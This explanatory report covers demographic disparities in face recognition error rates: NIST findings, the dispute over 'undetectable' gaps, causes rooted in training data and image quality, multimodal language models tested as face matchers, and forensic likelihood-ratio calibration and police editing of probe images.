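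The 2019 figures above cover only people aged 35 to 50, so they should be compared with the ratio of 358 cautiously. Imperial-002's false match rate was about 1 in 29,000 for Polish men and 1 in 500 for Ghanaian women, a ratio of 59. Yitu-003's was about 1 in 31,000 for Polish men and 1 in 5,400 for Ghanaian men, a ratio of 6. Age explains some of the difference between those ratios and 358. Among the ten best algorithms of 2025, people over 65 had on average 2.9 times as many false matches as people aged 20 to 35. Women had 4.6 times as many as men, and West Africans had 23 times as many as Eastern Europeans. The leading algorithms therefore still have gaps of the size NIST found in 2019.

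A ratio of the worst group to the best is easy to understand but unstable, since both rates are estimates and a chance dip in the lower one inflates the result. NIST therefore also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates:

worst rate / (rate₁ × rate₂ × … × rateₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose four groups have 1, 10, 10 and 100 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The worst rate is 100 times the best and 10 times the geometric mean. If chance halves the lowest rate, the first ratio doubles to 200, while the second rises only to about 12. Wrong labels can also distort the rates. If a visa office files one person's photos under two names, a correct match between them counts as false, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries.

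Some companies have narrowed their gaps. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies with algorithms among the 20 most accurate and at least four versions in NIST's records. At Toshiba, Idemia and ROC, the gaps by region, sex and age all shrank over time. SenseTime's grew, and the other companies had mixed results. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the federation that his company sees a racial gap of a factor of about 1.5 in practice. No published test accompanies that figure, but it could be right for his company's customers, whose photos and populations differ from NIST's.

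A separate table covers searches, the task police use most. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated in December 2025) explains that the gallery holds border photos of about 350,000 people from four regions and that the probe images are visa-style portraits. The highlighted examples compare each group's false positive identification rate with that of Eastern European women. The rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women in one example and about 19 times as high for West African women in another. In the most even example, no group's rate was more than three times as high.

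The gallery itself causes part of these gaps, because it holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. In an algorithm that searches by comparing the probe image with each gallery face in turn, as most do, the rate is approximately

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

where N is the number of people in the gallery. This approximation, from NIST, holds when false matches are rare. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, N can stand for the number of people from that group. East Asian women have 3.4 times as many gallery entries as Eastern European women, so a factor of 200 in searches implies a factor of about 60 per comparison. For West African women the correction goes the other way, and 19 becomes about 50. An algorithm with no gap at all per comparison would still give East Asian women about three times as many false alarms in this gallery, so the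 most even example may be close to parity.

### The dispute over "undetectable" gaps

Critics and defenders of face recognition both claimed support from the 2019 study. Joy Buolamwini called it "a comprehensive rebuttal" of researchers and vendors who denied that bias was still a problem, Biometric Update reported. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (February 2020) that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups.

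Grother and colleagues reported that "some developers" had supplied highly accurate one-to-many search algorithms whose gaps in false positives were "undetectable". They named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. The finding covered only false positives in searches of mugshots. It did not extend to one-to-one matching, where even accurate algorithms such as Imperial-002 had large gaps.

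The main search trials were also narrow. One compared Black men with white men, using a gallery of 800,000 of each. The other two compared men with women, one among white people and the other among Black people. Everyone was between 20 and 40. The trials included no American Indians, who had the highest false match rates in the one-to-one mugshot tests. Many other search algorithms gave Black women about ten times as many false positives as the comparison group.

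The association also reversed NIST's statement about accuracy and fairness. NIST had said that the most equitable search algorithms were among the most accurate, but some other accurate algorithms had large gaps. Imperial-000 produced many more false positives for Black women, yet its miss rates in NIST's charts were roughly 0.2% to 0.5%, compared with roughly 0.5% to 2% for Idemia-4, an older algorithm with almost no gap. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* makes the same reversal, attributing "undetectable" gaps to the most accurate search algorithms in general.

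Part of the industry's argument is correct. If several companies could build accurate search software without a measurable error gap between Black and white people, the technology does not make such gaps unavoidable. Grother and colleagues considered the result important for that reason. The result also makes a police force's choice of product matter more, since a force that buys software with a large gap could have bought better software.

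The association also argued that the gaps are large only in relative terms. Of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any group. In one of NIST's examples, the rates were 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, made a similar argument. More than half of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had false match rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women when the threshold was set to give white men a rate of 0.01%.

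This argument is good for unlocking a phone, because few strangers ever try, but weak for searches, which compare each probe image with many faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, searching for a Black woman who is not in a gallery of 10,000 other Black women would produce ten false matches on average. At 0.01%, the same search for a white man among white men would produce one. Operators of large galleries must therefore use far stricter thresholds than phone makers do. By NIST's formula, limiting false alarms to 1 in 100 searches of a million faces requires a false match rate of 1 in 100 million.

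ITIF also noted that at least six of the most accurate search algorithms had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold, and fewer at another. A gap may therefore appear or disappear when a police force uses a different threshold from the one tested.

The association had a stronger case about Somalia, whose rates are far higher than its neighbours'. One accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for Ethiopians, and the association suspected wrong labels or differences in how the photos were taken. Grother and colleagues had already considered wrong labels and rejected that explanation. They had 1.7 million comparisons of Somali men, and scores were also high between Somalis and Ethiopians, who are unlikely to be the same person recorded under two names. They did not settle on another cause. Even without Somalia, the table above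 shows Imperial-002 with a rate for Vietnamese men more than 40 times that for Polish men.

On police investigations, the association quoted NIST's remark that gaps in false positives are "immaterial" when software always returns a fixed number of candidates. This is correct in a limited sense, since such software returns candidates in every search, whatever the race of the person searched for. But a human reviewer must then reject the wrong candidates, and NIST did not test how well people do that. The association said American police had used the technology for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest and credited this human check, but by March 2026 at least nine such arrests were known.

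### General multimodal models as face matchers

All the systems so far were built for faces. Multimodal language models, the technology behind chatbots that accept images, can also try to judge whether two photos show the same person. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, eight of them general-purpose and one, FaceLLM-8B, adapted to faces. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two images showed the same person, and used the answer as a similarity score. They dropped one model because it gave only two different answers.

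The main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. On IJB-C, a collection with many photos and video frames of each person, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest rate, 5.1%, and the best general-purpose model had 8.5%. Another collection, RFW, has equal numbers of comparisons for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces but fewer images per person. On RFW, FaceLLM-8B's rate rose to 29.5%, and two models did little better than guessing.

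The group with the highest error rate depended on the dataset. On RFW, all eight models did worst on African faces, and FaceLLM-8B's equal error rate was 35.3% for them and 21.2% for Asian faces. On IJB-C, five of the eight models did worst on Caucasian faces, which Öztürk and colleagues contrast with the usual finding for face recognition. This contrast is less clear because they computed each group's equal error rate at that group's own threshold. As in the academic papers that NIST criticised, this hides differences that appear when all groups share a threshold.

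They also reported false match rates at a shared threshold, where FaceLLM-8B had the widest gap between groups on RFW. The published difference and ratio imply false match rates of about 13% for its best group and 61% for its worst. Ovis1.5, a general-purpose model, had almost equal rates for every group because it did little better than guessing on all of them, with an equal error rate of 49%.

The IJB-C results come from at most 10,000 comparisons, with only 670 to 800 within each of the three smaller ethnic groups, far too few to measure the rare false matches in NIST's tables. Öztürk and colleagues used only one prompt and no model above 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. The models' slowness is also an obstacle to police use. Each model took about 20 days to score the IJB-C sample on a high-end graphics processor, partly because many comparisons involved hundreds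 of image pairs.

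## Why faces from some groups are confused more often

The most common explanation for the gaps that NIST measured is that the training data contains too few faces from some groups. Experiments partly support this, but they also show that equal numbers of training faces do not produce equal error rates.

### How a network learns to tell faces apart

Face recognition software first finds the face in a photo, then rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network turns the cropped picture, often only 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, which is a vector of typically 512 numbers. The software rescales this vector to length 1, so each face corresponds to a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The cosine similarity of two faces depends only on the angle between their points. This angle should be small for two photos of the same person,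 and it is usually close to 90 degrees for photos of two strangers, which gives a cosine similarity near 0.

Nobody tells the network which facial features to measure. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe how a common training method called ArcFace finds them. It gives each person in the training data a reference point on the sphere, called a class centre, and adjusts the network so that photos land near the right centre. The loss on one photo is

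loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_c) ) ]

θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the right person's centre. The sum runs over every other person c in the training data, and θ_c is the angle between the embedding and that person's centre. The scale s, which Linghu and colleagues set to 64, magnifies small differences. The margin m, set to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), is included to make the task harder.

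Suppose a photo's embedding is 40 degrees from the right centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. It is already closer to the right centre, but the margin makes the 40 degrees count as 69. The fraction in the formula falls from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the loss is high. Training lowers the loss by pulling the embedding towards the right centre and pushing it away from the wrong ones, most strongly from the nearest.

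The system discards the centres after training, because most of the people in a police search were not in the training data. Instead, it compares embeddings directly. It can distinguish two people it was not trained on only if they differ in details that the network learned to use.

### How members of a rare group end up close together

The faces in MS1MV3, a public training set of about 91,000 people, are 76.3% white and 2.6% Indian, according to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022). When the network trains on a photo of an Indian person, nearly all the wrong centres belong to people who are not Indian. It can move the photo's embedding away from most of them by using traits that many Indian people share. Details that distinguish one Indian face from another help only with the few remaining centres, and mistakes among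 those add little to the average loss. The network may therefore give Indian people it has never seen embeddings that lie close together. White people get more distinct embeddings because training had to separate tens of thousands of white faces from one another.

Kolla and Savadamuthu found signs of this crowding when they trained one type of network on 16 different sets of faces. They used an index that rises when faces form tight, well-separated clusters by race. Faces formed tighter clusters when their groups were missing from the training data. For African and Asian faces, the index was 158 when the network had trained on those two groups and 2,323 when it had trained only on white and Indian faces. For white and Indian faces, it was 318 after training on them and 824 after training on the other two groups.

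The crowding also appears in networks trained on large public datasets. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) found each test face's 128 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 54,000 people, balanced by race and sex. They then estimated how close together those neighbours were. Non-white people and women tended to be in denser regions. Photos of the same person were about equally close together in every racial group, so the racial groups differed in how far apart different people were.

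They then chose a threshold that produced one false match per 1,000 comparisons between white faces and applied it to all four racial groups in the RFW test collection. The most accurate of their four networks made 6.7 false matches per 1,000 comparisons between African faces, 5.4 between Indian faces and 4.8 between Asian faces. Adjusting the similarity scores for density, without retraining the network, reduced these rates to 1.7, 1.4 and 1.2. Each rate comes from about 50 million comparisons, so chance has little effect on them.

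The exact size of the correction is less informative, because it depends on the number of neighbours. Two of the other networks had almost no false matches for non-white people with 10 neighbours instead of 128, but still had about 3 to 5 per 1,000 with 1,024 neighbours. Most of the gap seems to come from crowding, but this experiment cannot show how much of the crowding is caused by scarce training data and how much by real likeness between faces.

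### How a small shift multiplies false matches

Suppose that different-person scores in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In group B, the curve has the same shape but an average of 0.05. The curves overlap so much that a random pair from B scores higher than a random pair from A only 64% of the time. The false match rate at a threshold τ is the area under the curve to the right of τ:

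FMR = 1 − Φ((τ − μ) / σ)

In this formula, μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

| Shared threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15,866 | 30,854 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 12 |

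The same small shift doubles the false match rate at a loose threshold and multiplies it by 12 at a strict one, because a bell curve drops by a larger factor with each step towards its end. Raising the threshold still sharply reduces false matches in both groups. If the system knew each person's group, setting group B's threshold 0.05 higher than group A's would remove the gap.

For African faces, the ratio of 6.7 in the *DenseFace* test corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the curves were exact bell curves, that shift would produce a ratio of about 17 at a threshold that gave white people one false match per million. Real curves differ in shape as well as position, so two groups with the same average score can have very different false match rates. In the example, if group B's average stayed at 0 but its standard deviation widened to 0.12, it would have 43 false matches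 per 100,000 at the threshold of 0.4, more than the shift produced.

### What happens when the training data changes

The first evidence on training data was indirect. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) compared the pooled scores of eight Western algorithms with those of five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea. The main test used about 3.4 million pairs of white faces and 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At the low false match rates that security systems need, each pool did better on faces from its own region. In a smaller test with 40 pairs from each group, matched for age and sex, both pools did better on white faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western pool.

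Where developers work is only a rough guide to which faces they trained on, and Phillips and colleagues did not have the training data. They also compared the groups at equal false match rates, so they measured a gap in recognising the right person, not in false matches. NIST later provided better evidence when it found that a number of algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern of false matches. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, those algorithms should have confused them more often too.

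Kolla and Savadamuthu tested the explanation by changing the training data while keeping the network the same. Their main source contained images of 7,000 people from each of four groups. The table shows the percentage of RFW pairs that the network classified correctly.

| Test faces | Trained on the other three groups | Trained equally on all four | Trained on MS1MV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 83.1 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
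| Asian | 85.6 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| White | 92.1 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Indian | 92.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |

Adding African faces to the training data cut the error rate on African faces from 17% to 5%. The added faces also made the training set a third larger, but accuracy on white faces rose by only one point, so size explains little of the improvement. When the groups had equal shares of the training data, accuracy was still 2.6 points higher on white faces than on Asian faces, the same gap as after training on MS1MV3, which is larger and heavily white.

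These figures understate the benefit of balancing because they use each group's own best threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu also calculated the threshold each group would need for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The four thresholds were similar after balanced training, but after training on MS1MV3 the white group could use a looser threshold than the others. Under one shared threshold, balanced training would therefore have narrowed the gap in false matches, even though the gap in accuracy stayed the same.

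In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tried 89 mixes of the same four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person. Equal shares gave 71.7% accuracy on African and Asian faces and 80.7% on white faces. Raising the African share to 30% narrowed the widest gap from 9.0 to 7.6 points without lowering average accuracy. They concluded that a skewed mix can be fairer than a balanced one. The general point is sound, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because a mix with 28% African faces had a gap of 9.1 points, which suggests that differences this small may be due to chance.

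Balancing training data by sex gives similar results. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) compares networks trained on seven mixes of men and women. On white people's mugshots, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a network trained on equal numbers of each recognised 99.2% of men and 97.5% of women. A network trained only on women recognised 90.9% of men and 97.7% of women. Training only on women thus greatly reduced accuracy for men but raised it by only 0.2 points for women.

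### What the 2026 work on the tail adds

A strict threshold depends on a tiny fraction of pairs. To get a false match rate of 1 in a million from 100 million different-person scores, a tester sets the threshold at the hundredth highest score. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), when the people in a test also appeared in the training data, their highest different-person scores fall, while most of their scores barely change. Training can therefore change the false match rate greatly with very little effect on the average score.

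Linghu and colleagues argue that balancing the training data mainly improves the averages and leaves the tail uncorrected. They applied one threshold to all groups and measured inequality in false match rates with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same rate and 1 when one group has all the false matches. On BFW, a test collection balanced by ethnicity and sex, the coefficient was 0.82 after training on a skewed dataset and 0.44 after training on a balanced one. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the skewed dataset was also larger, though a larger dataset would normally help.

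On RFW, the index was 0.64 after both kinds of training, but this is weak evidence about the effect of balancing because the index seems to rest on very few errors. The published RFW values move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were just 11 false matches spread over four groups. By the same arithmetic, the BFW values rest on a few dozen false matches.

Linghu and colleagues added a second term to the loss to correct the tail. For each training photo, this term takes the ten most similar photos of other people from the same ethnic group and pushes their embeddings away from its own. The table shows the effect on the BFW index.

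| Network and training data | ArcFace alone | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, skewed data | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Smaller network, balanced data | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Larger network, balanced data | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The share of same-person pairs that the networks recognised stayed level or rose slightly. Developers need ethnicity labels for the training photos but not to run the finished system. Because the photos were the same in both columns, the improvement shows that part of the gap comes from the training objective and not only from whose faces are in the data. The larger network trained on balanced data began with more inequality than the smaller one, although it was more accurate on RFW and its accuracy varied less between groups. A buyer who looked only at accuracy by group would therefore have chosen the less equal system.

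### Shared sex and ancestry

People of the same sex and ancestry share facial features, and face recognition algorithms use some of them. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial algorithms on images of 333 volunteers. In all five, the top similarity scores between different people were higher for pairs of the same race and sex than for pairs who differed in both. The same team had reported this effect for one algorithm in 2019. An iris recognition algorithm did not show the effect, so not all biometric systems have it.

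Race and sex accounted for 10% of the variation in face scores on average, and from 6% to 14% depending on the algorithm. When Howard and colleagues removed the score patterns linked to race and sex, the effect of race and sex on scores shrank, but scores for the same person also became harder to separate from scores for different people. Vendors could therefore reduce the effect, but their algorithms would be somewhat less accurate.

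This explains why most false matches pair people of the same sex and ancestry, but not why two Ghanaian men get a false match more often than two Polish men, since the men in each pair share both. NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity, and adds that underrepresentation in training can shift a whole group's scores. These explanations are compatible, because anatomy influences which strangers look alike and training influences how well the network separates them. Howard's team also found that the difference between groups varied with age: Black men under 40 had a higher false match rate than white men of that age, but among men 40 and over, white men had the higher rate.

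### Skin tone, hair and make-up

Dark skin itself does not seem to cause false matches in well-lit photos, though press reports often blame it. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, describes a test by Krishnapriya and colleagues using mugshots of Black men. They compared pairs of different men that scored just above a threshold of 1 false match in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score range. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have included more of the darkest faces. Three observers rated every face on a six-step scale, and the two sets had nearly the same mix of skin tones. A repeat with colour-corrected photos and automated ratings gave the same result. Skin tone may still matter in badly lit photos, which this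 test did not include.

Hairstyle has a clearer effect, though mainly on missed matches. Vítor Albiero and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, found that the face usually filled 25% to 45% of the image in women's mugshots and 45% to 70% in men's, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. When they masked the images and selected men whose visible face area matched the women's, the women's higher rate of missed matches disappeared among both Black and white people, but their higher rate of false matches remained.

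Matching the visible area of the face does not remove make-up, so this experiment cannot measure how much cosmetics contribute. Face shape seems to contribute little. In a separate test on white men and women, the researchers balanced the two groups by the ratio of face width to height, and women's different-person scores were still higher than men's.

The review attributes the remaining gap to women's faces being inherently more similar, on the evidence that women's embeddings merged into clusters sooner than men's. But those embeddings came from a network trained on fewer women than men, and a network that had learned women's faces poorly would produce the same result. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) finds higher similarity among African, Asian and Indian people than among white people. Those scores also come from a network, so they cannot show whether the people look more alike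 or the network has failed to learn how they differ.

### Face size and image quality

How much of the picture a face fills can also distort experiments on training data. Two studies used the same photo collections and training method but got opposite results on whether a network does better on Asian faces when trained only on Asian faces or only on white faces. In Gwilliam and colleagues' study, the network trained on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian test faces, and the one trained on white faces scored 76.4%. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's study, the scores were 89.2% and 77.7%.

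The likely reason is how the photos were framed. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that faces filled more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training photos than in the test photos, and they resized the photos to a common size. Kolla and Savadamuthu first cropped every photo to the face. Other training settings differed too, so this is not certain. Systems that crop faces in a standard way should avoid most of the problem.

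Image quality is another possible cause, since photos of one group may be sharper or better lit than photos of another. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) tests this with a collection whose image quality is similar across groups. At a threshold that gave white men 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, every group had a lower false match rate than in two other collections, and the gap between men and women was smaller. Groups still differed, and the largest differences in recognising the right person were between races.

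## Dark, blurred and otherwise unfamiliar images

A police search often starts from a frame of security camera video in which the face is small, dark, blurred or turned away, while the gallery photos are usually clear portraits. Most of the error gaps described so far come from comparing one good photo with another, so they don't show how much a poor image adds to the errors, or for whom.

### How a poor image loses detail

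A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has a brightness value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a network can use only the differences between these values. Several common faults remove them:

- At low resolution, each pixel averages the light from a larger patch of skin. Software can enlarge a face 32 pixels wide to the 112 pixels that a network expects, but this does not bring back the lost detail.
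- Motion blur averages neighbouring pixels along the direction of movement, which smears edges such as the eyelids.
- Compression discards fine variations to save space and can add blocky patterns.
- A steep camera angle hides part of the face and changes the apparent distances between features. NIST notes that this can happen to very tall or short people if nobody adjusts the camera.
- Underexposure squeezes the values together near 0, and overexposure pushes them up to 255, where differences disappear.

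Exposure affects racial groups differently because dark skin reflects less light. Suppose a camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives, and a fold in the skin reflects 10% less light than the skin around it. The fold is 20 levels darker than its surroundings on a face with a brightness of 200, but only 3 levels darker on a face with a brightness of 30, where camera noise or compression can erase the difference. If an operator sets the exposure for light skin, a dark face can therefore lose so much detail that the system gives two photos of the same person a low similarity score and misses the match. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) reports that wrinkles and moles are typically less visible on very dark skin even in normal pictures.

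Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured skin brightness in 127,319 photos from MORPH, a collection of American mugshots. Average brightness was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. They then set the thresholds of two face matchers, the open-source ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product, so that white men had 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons. The table shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons. "Badly exposed" means both photos were among the darkest 5% of the collection for Black people, or the brightest 5% for white people.

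| Group | ArcFace, medium brightness | ArcFace, badly exposed | Commercial, medium brightness | Commercial, badly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| White women | 35.9 | 101 | 52.8 | 92.1 |
| Black men | 37.4 | 46.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Black women | 327 | 519 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

Bad exposure increased false matches in every group, but it explains little of the racial gap. At medium brightness, ArcFace still falsely matched Black women 34 times as often as white men. The commercial product falsely matched Black people less often than white people of the same sex, so the choice of product affected the gap more than exposure did.

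When one photo was dark and the other bright, false matches fell and misses rose. Police searches can pair a dark street image with a well-lit mugshot in the same way, so underexposure in these searches probably causes mainly misses.

Poor exposure can also harm light-skinned people. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold et al., 2025) found that white women in the MORPH dataset had lower same-person scores than Black women, partly because many of their photos were overexposed. Choosing pairs of photos with better-spread brightness reduced the gap by up to 57.6%. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that in a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security trial with 575 volunteers, about 97% of errors came from the cameras and 3% from the matching algorithms. One of the four camera systems gave better results for darker-skinned people with every algorithm.

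### Blur and low resolution in searches

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used each person's newest MORPH photo as the probe image and the older ones as the gallery. They blurred the probe images in five steps and, in a separate test, shrank them from 224 pixels wide to as few as 28. They counted how often the top result was the wrong person even though the right one was in the gallery. With ArcFace, this happened in more than 1% of searches for women at the heaviest blur and in more than 10% at the lowest resolution. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people.

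Scores between images of different people barely changed, but scores between images of the same person fell until, in some searches, a stranger scored higher than the right person. Two other networks, trained with methods that account for image quality, showed the same pattern.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a gallery of 167 others. About half the searches were for someone who was in the gallery. False positives were most common near the original image quality and mostly became rarer as the images got worse, though low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. Misses increased, especially with blur and low resolution.

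The two studies used different rules for reporting a match. Cuellar and colleagues reported a match only if its score reached a fixed threshold. A badly blurred face scores low against everyone, so it rarely matches a stranger under that rule. Bhatta and colleagues always took the top result, however low its score. A poor image is therefore most dangerous to innocent people when the software has to return a match.

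In tests by Cuellar and colleagues, Black women had the highest false positive rates under many conditions and white men often had the lowest, but this gap narrowed as image quality fell. False negative rates were generally highest for Asian and Black women, and that gap widened as quality fell. Only 5% of the generated faces were Black, and they may have been less varied than real Black faces, which would raise their false positive rate.

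Cuellar and colleagues also argue that even on poor images, face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite a false positive rate of 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But that rate applies to single comparisons. Their searches covered only 167 faces, while a police search can cover millions.

### The 2026 study of simulated surveillance video

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Zeno Geradts, Netherlands Forensic Institute, November 2026) tests face matchers on synthetic people, because few collections of real surveillance footage include many people from each ancestry group and record who they are. Geradts generated 4,991 people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, sex and age. Image generators produced passport photos of each person and pictures of the person in everyday scenes, such as shops and streets at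 night. Geradts degraded these scenes into security camera stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and also simulated video from six types of camera. Eight face matchers, including a commercial system used in forensic work, compared 689,484 pairs of images. When a pair showed two different people, both had the same ancestry and sex.

Each matcher had a separate threshold for each type of image, set to give 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons overall. The results therefore show how false matches were spread across groups, but can't show whether poor images produced more of them. On passport photos, the groups hardly differed. On stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. The table gives the commercial system's results.

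| Images | Missed matches | Group with the most false matches | Its rate relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes at high quality | 13.2% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.7 |
| Security camera stills | 17.1% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.4 |
| Video | 44.0% | Indonesian | 2.5 |

The ratios are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the stills, for example, runs from 1.6 to 5.9. But all the systems ranked the groups similarly.

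The gap was already present in the high-quality scenes, so blur and compression cannot be its main cause. The differences on passport photos may be small because Geradts removed people whose passport photos looked too much like someone else's, which took out the pairs most likely to cause false matches on those photos. NIST found large gaps on good-quality real portraits.

Geradts also examined how experts express the strength of a match in court. They can convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio:

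LR = probability of this score if the images show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as probable if the images show the same person as if they show two different people. To convert a score into an LR, an expert needs a calibration, which is a formula fitted to pairs of images whose identities are known. If images of different people in one group often get high scores, a high score is weaker evidence that two images from that group show the same person. A single calibration fitted to everyone doesn't account for this, so it gives members of that group an LR that is too high.

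Across seven systems, the single calibration produced LRs that were on average about 2.1 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group. That is a more than fivefold difference between the two groups. If the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect is the person in the video at 1 to 1,000, a correct LR of 1,000 would raise the probability to 50%. With these errors, the probability would be about 68% for an Indonesian suspect and 28% for a Northern European one.

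Tests on real faces partly confirmed the result. On BFW, a single calibration overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white faces, and the range across groups was similar to that for synthetic faces. On RFW, which had better images, the range was about a third as large. The false match rate for white faces was 0.17 times the average on BFW and 0.13 times the average on RFW. Results for Asian faces were less consistent, as the calibration overstated their evidence on BFW and slightly understated it on RFW.

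The size of the bias is also uncertain because a second image generator produced a range of LR errors only about half as wide. The only set of real surveillance images had 130 people, mostly Croatian, which was too few to compare ancestry groups. Degrading the real photos in a larger collection, FairFace, barely changed the gap in false matches between groups. The highest group's false match rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest group's before the photos were degraded and 3.2 to 3.9 times after.

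The matcher that was most accurate on the stills had the widest range of likelihood ratio (LR) errors on video, so upgrading the software may not help. Geradts also tried rescaling each score according to how closely the probe image resembled 600 other faces, which requires no ancestry labels. One version roughly halved the range of errors on synthetic video. On the real surveillance images, however, it gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, which is evidence that both images show the same person.

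### Why official tests may not predict errors on street footage

NIST uses good frontal portraits to measure how false match rates differ between demographic groups. To measure differences in missed matches, it compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with good portraits. A test of British police software also used good-quality images. None of these tests covers a face 32 pixels wide in compressed video.

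Accuracy falls even with modest changes to the image. In NIST results from April 2023 that the Bipartisan Policy Center summarises, 45 of 105 search algorithms were more than 99% accurate when both the probe image and the 1.6 million gallery photos were mugshots. Only three were that accurate when the probe was a webcam image, and only three exceeded 90% when it was a side view. Newer algorithms probably do better, but no independent body publishes tests of systems in use across varied settings.

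Testers can also leave out the hardest images without noticing. At its default setting, the commercial system that Geradts tested found no face in 22% of the images, mostly stills and video with small faces. A tester who counted only the images in which it found a face would have overestimated its accuracy. Changing the minimum face size reduced the failures to 3.3%.

### Edited and substituted probe images

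Some officers have responded to a poor image by substituting photos of someone else. Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology* describes how New York detectives searched with a photo of a theft suspect and got no possible matches. They then submitted pictures of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect resembled, and picked a man from the results. Police later arrested him. He may have been guilty, but the second search relied on the detectives' impression of a likeness rather than an image of the suspect.

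*A Forensic Without the Science*, from the Center on Privacy & Technology and cited by Cuellar and colleagues, describes another case in which an officer pasted features from sharper photos onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching. ITPro's *NYPD 'abuses' facial recognition tech* reports that other departments have searched with artists' sketches, including the sheriff's offices of Maricopa County, Arizona, and Washington County, Oregon. The New York police replied that they had never arrested anyone on a face recognition match alone. Campus Safety's *NYPD Tampered with Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say* reports that they did not dispute the facts and said they were reviewing their procedures.

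A network computes one template from the whole picture and cannot separate the suspect's features from those an editor added. In an affidavit published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL, 2019), Garvie points out that a 99% score partly reflects these additions. A high score may therefore show only that someone in the gallery resembles the edited face.

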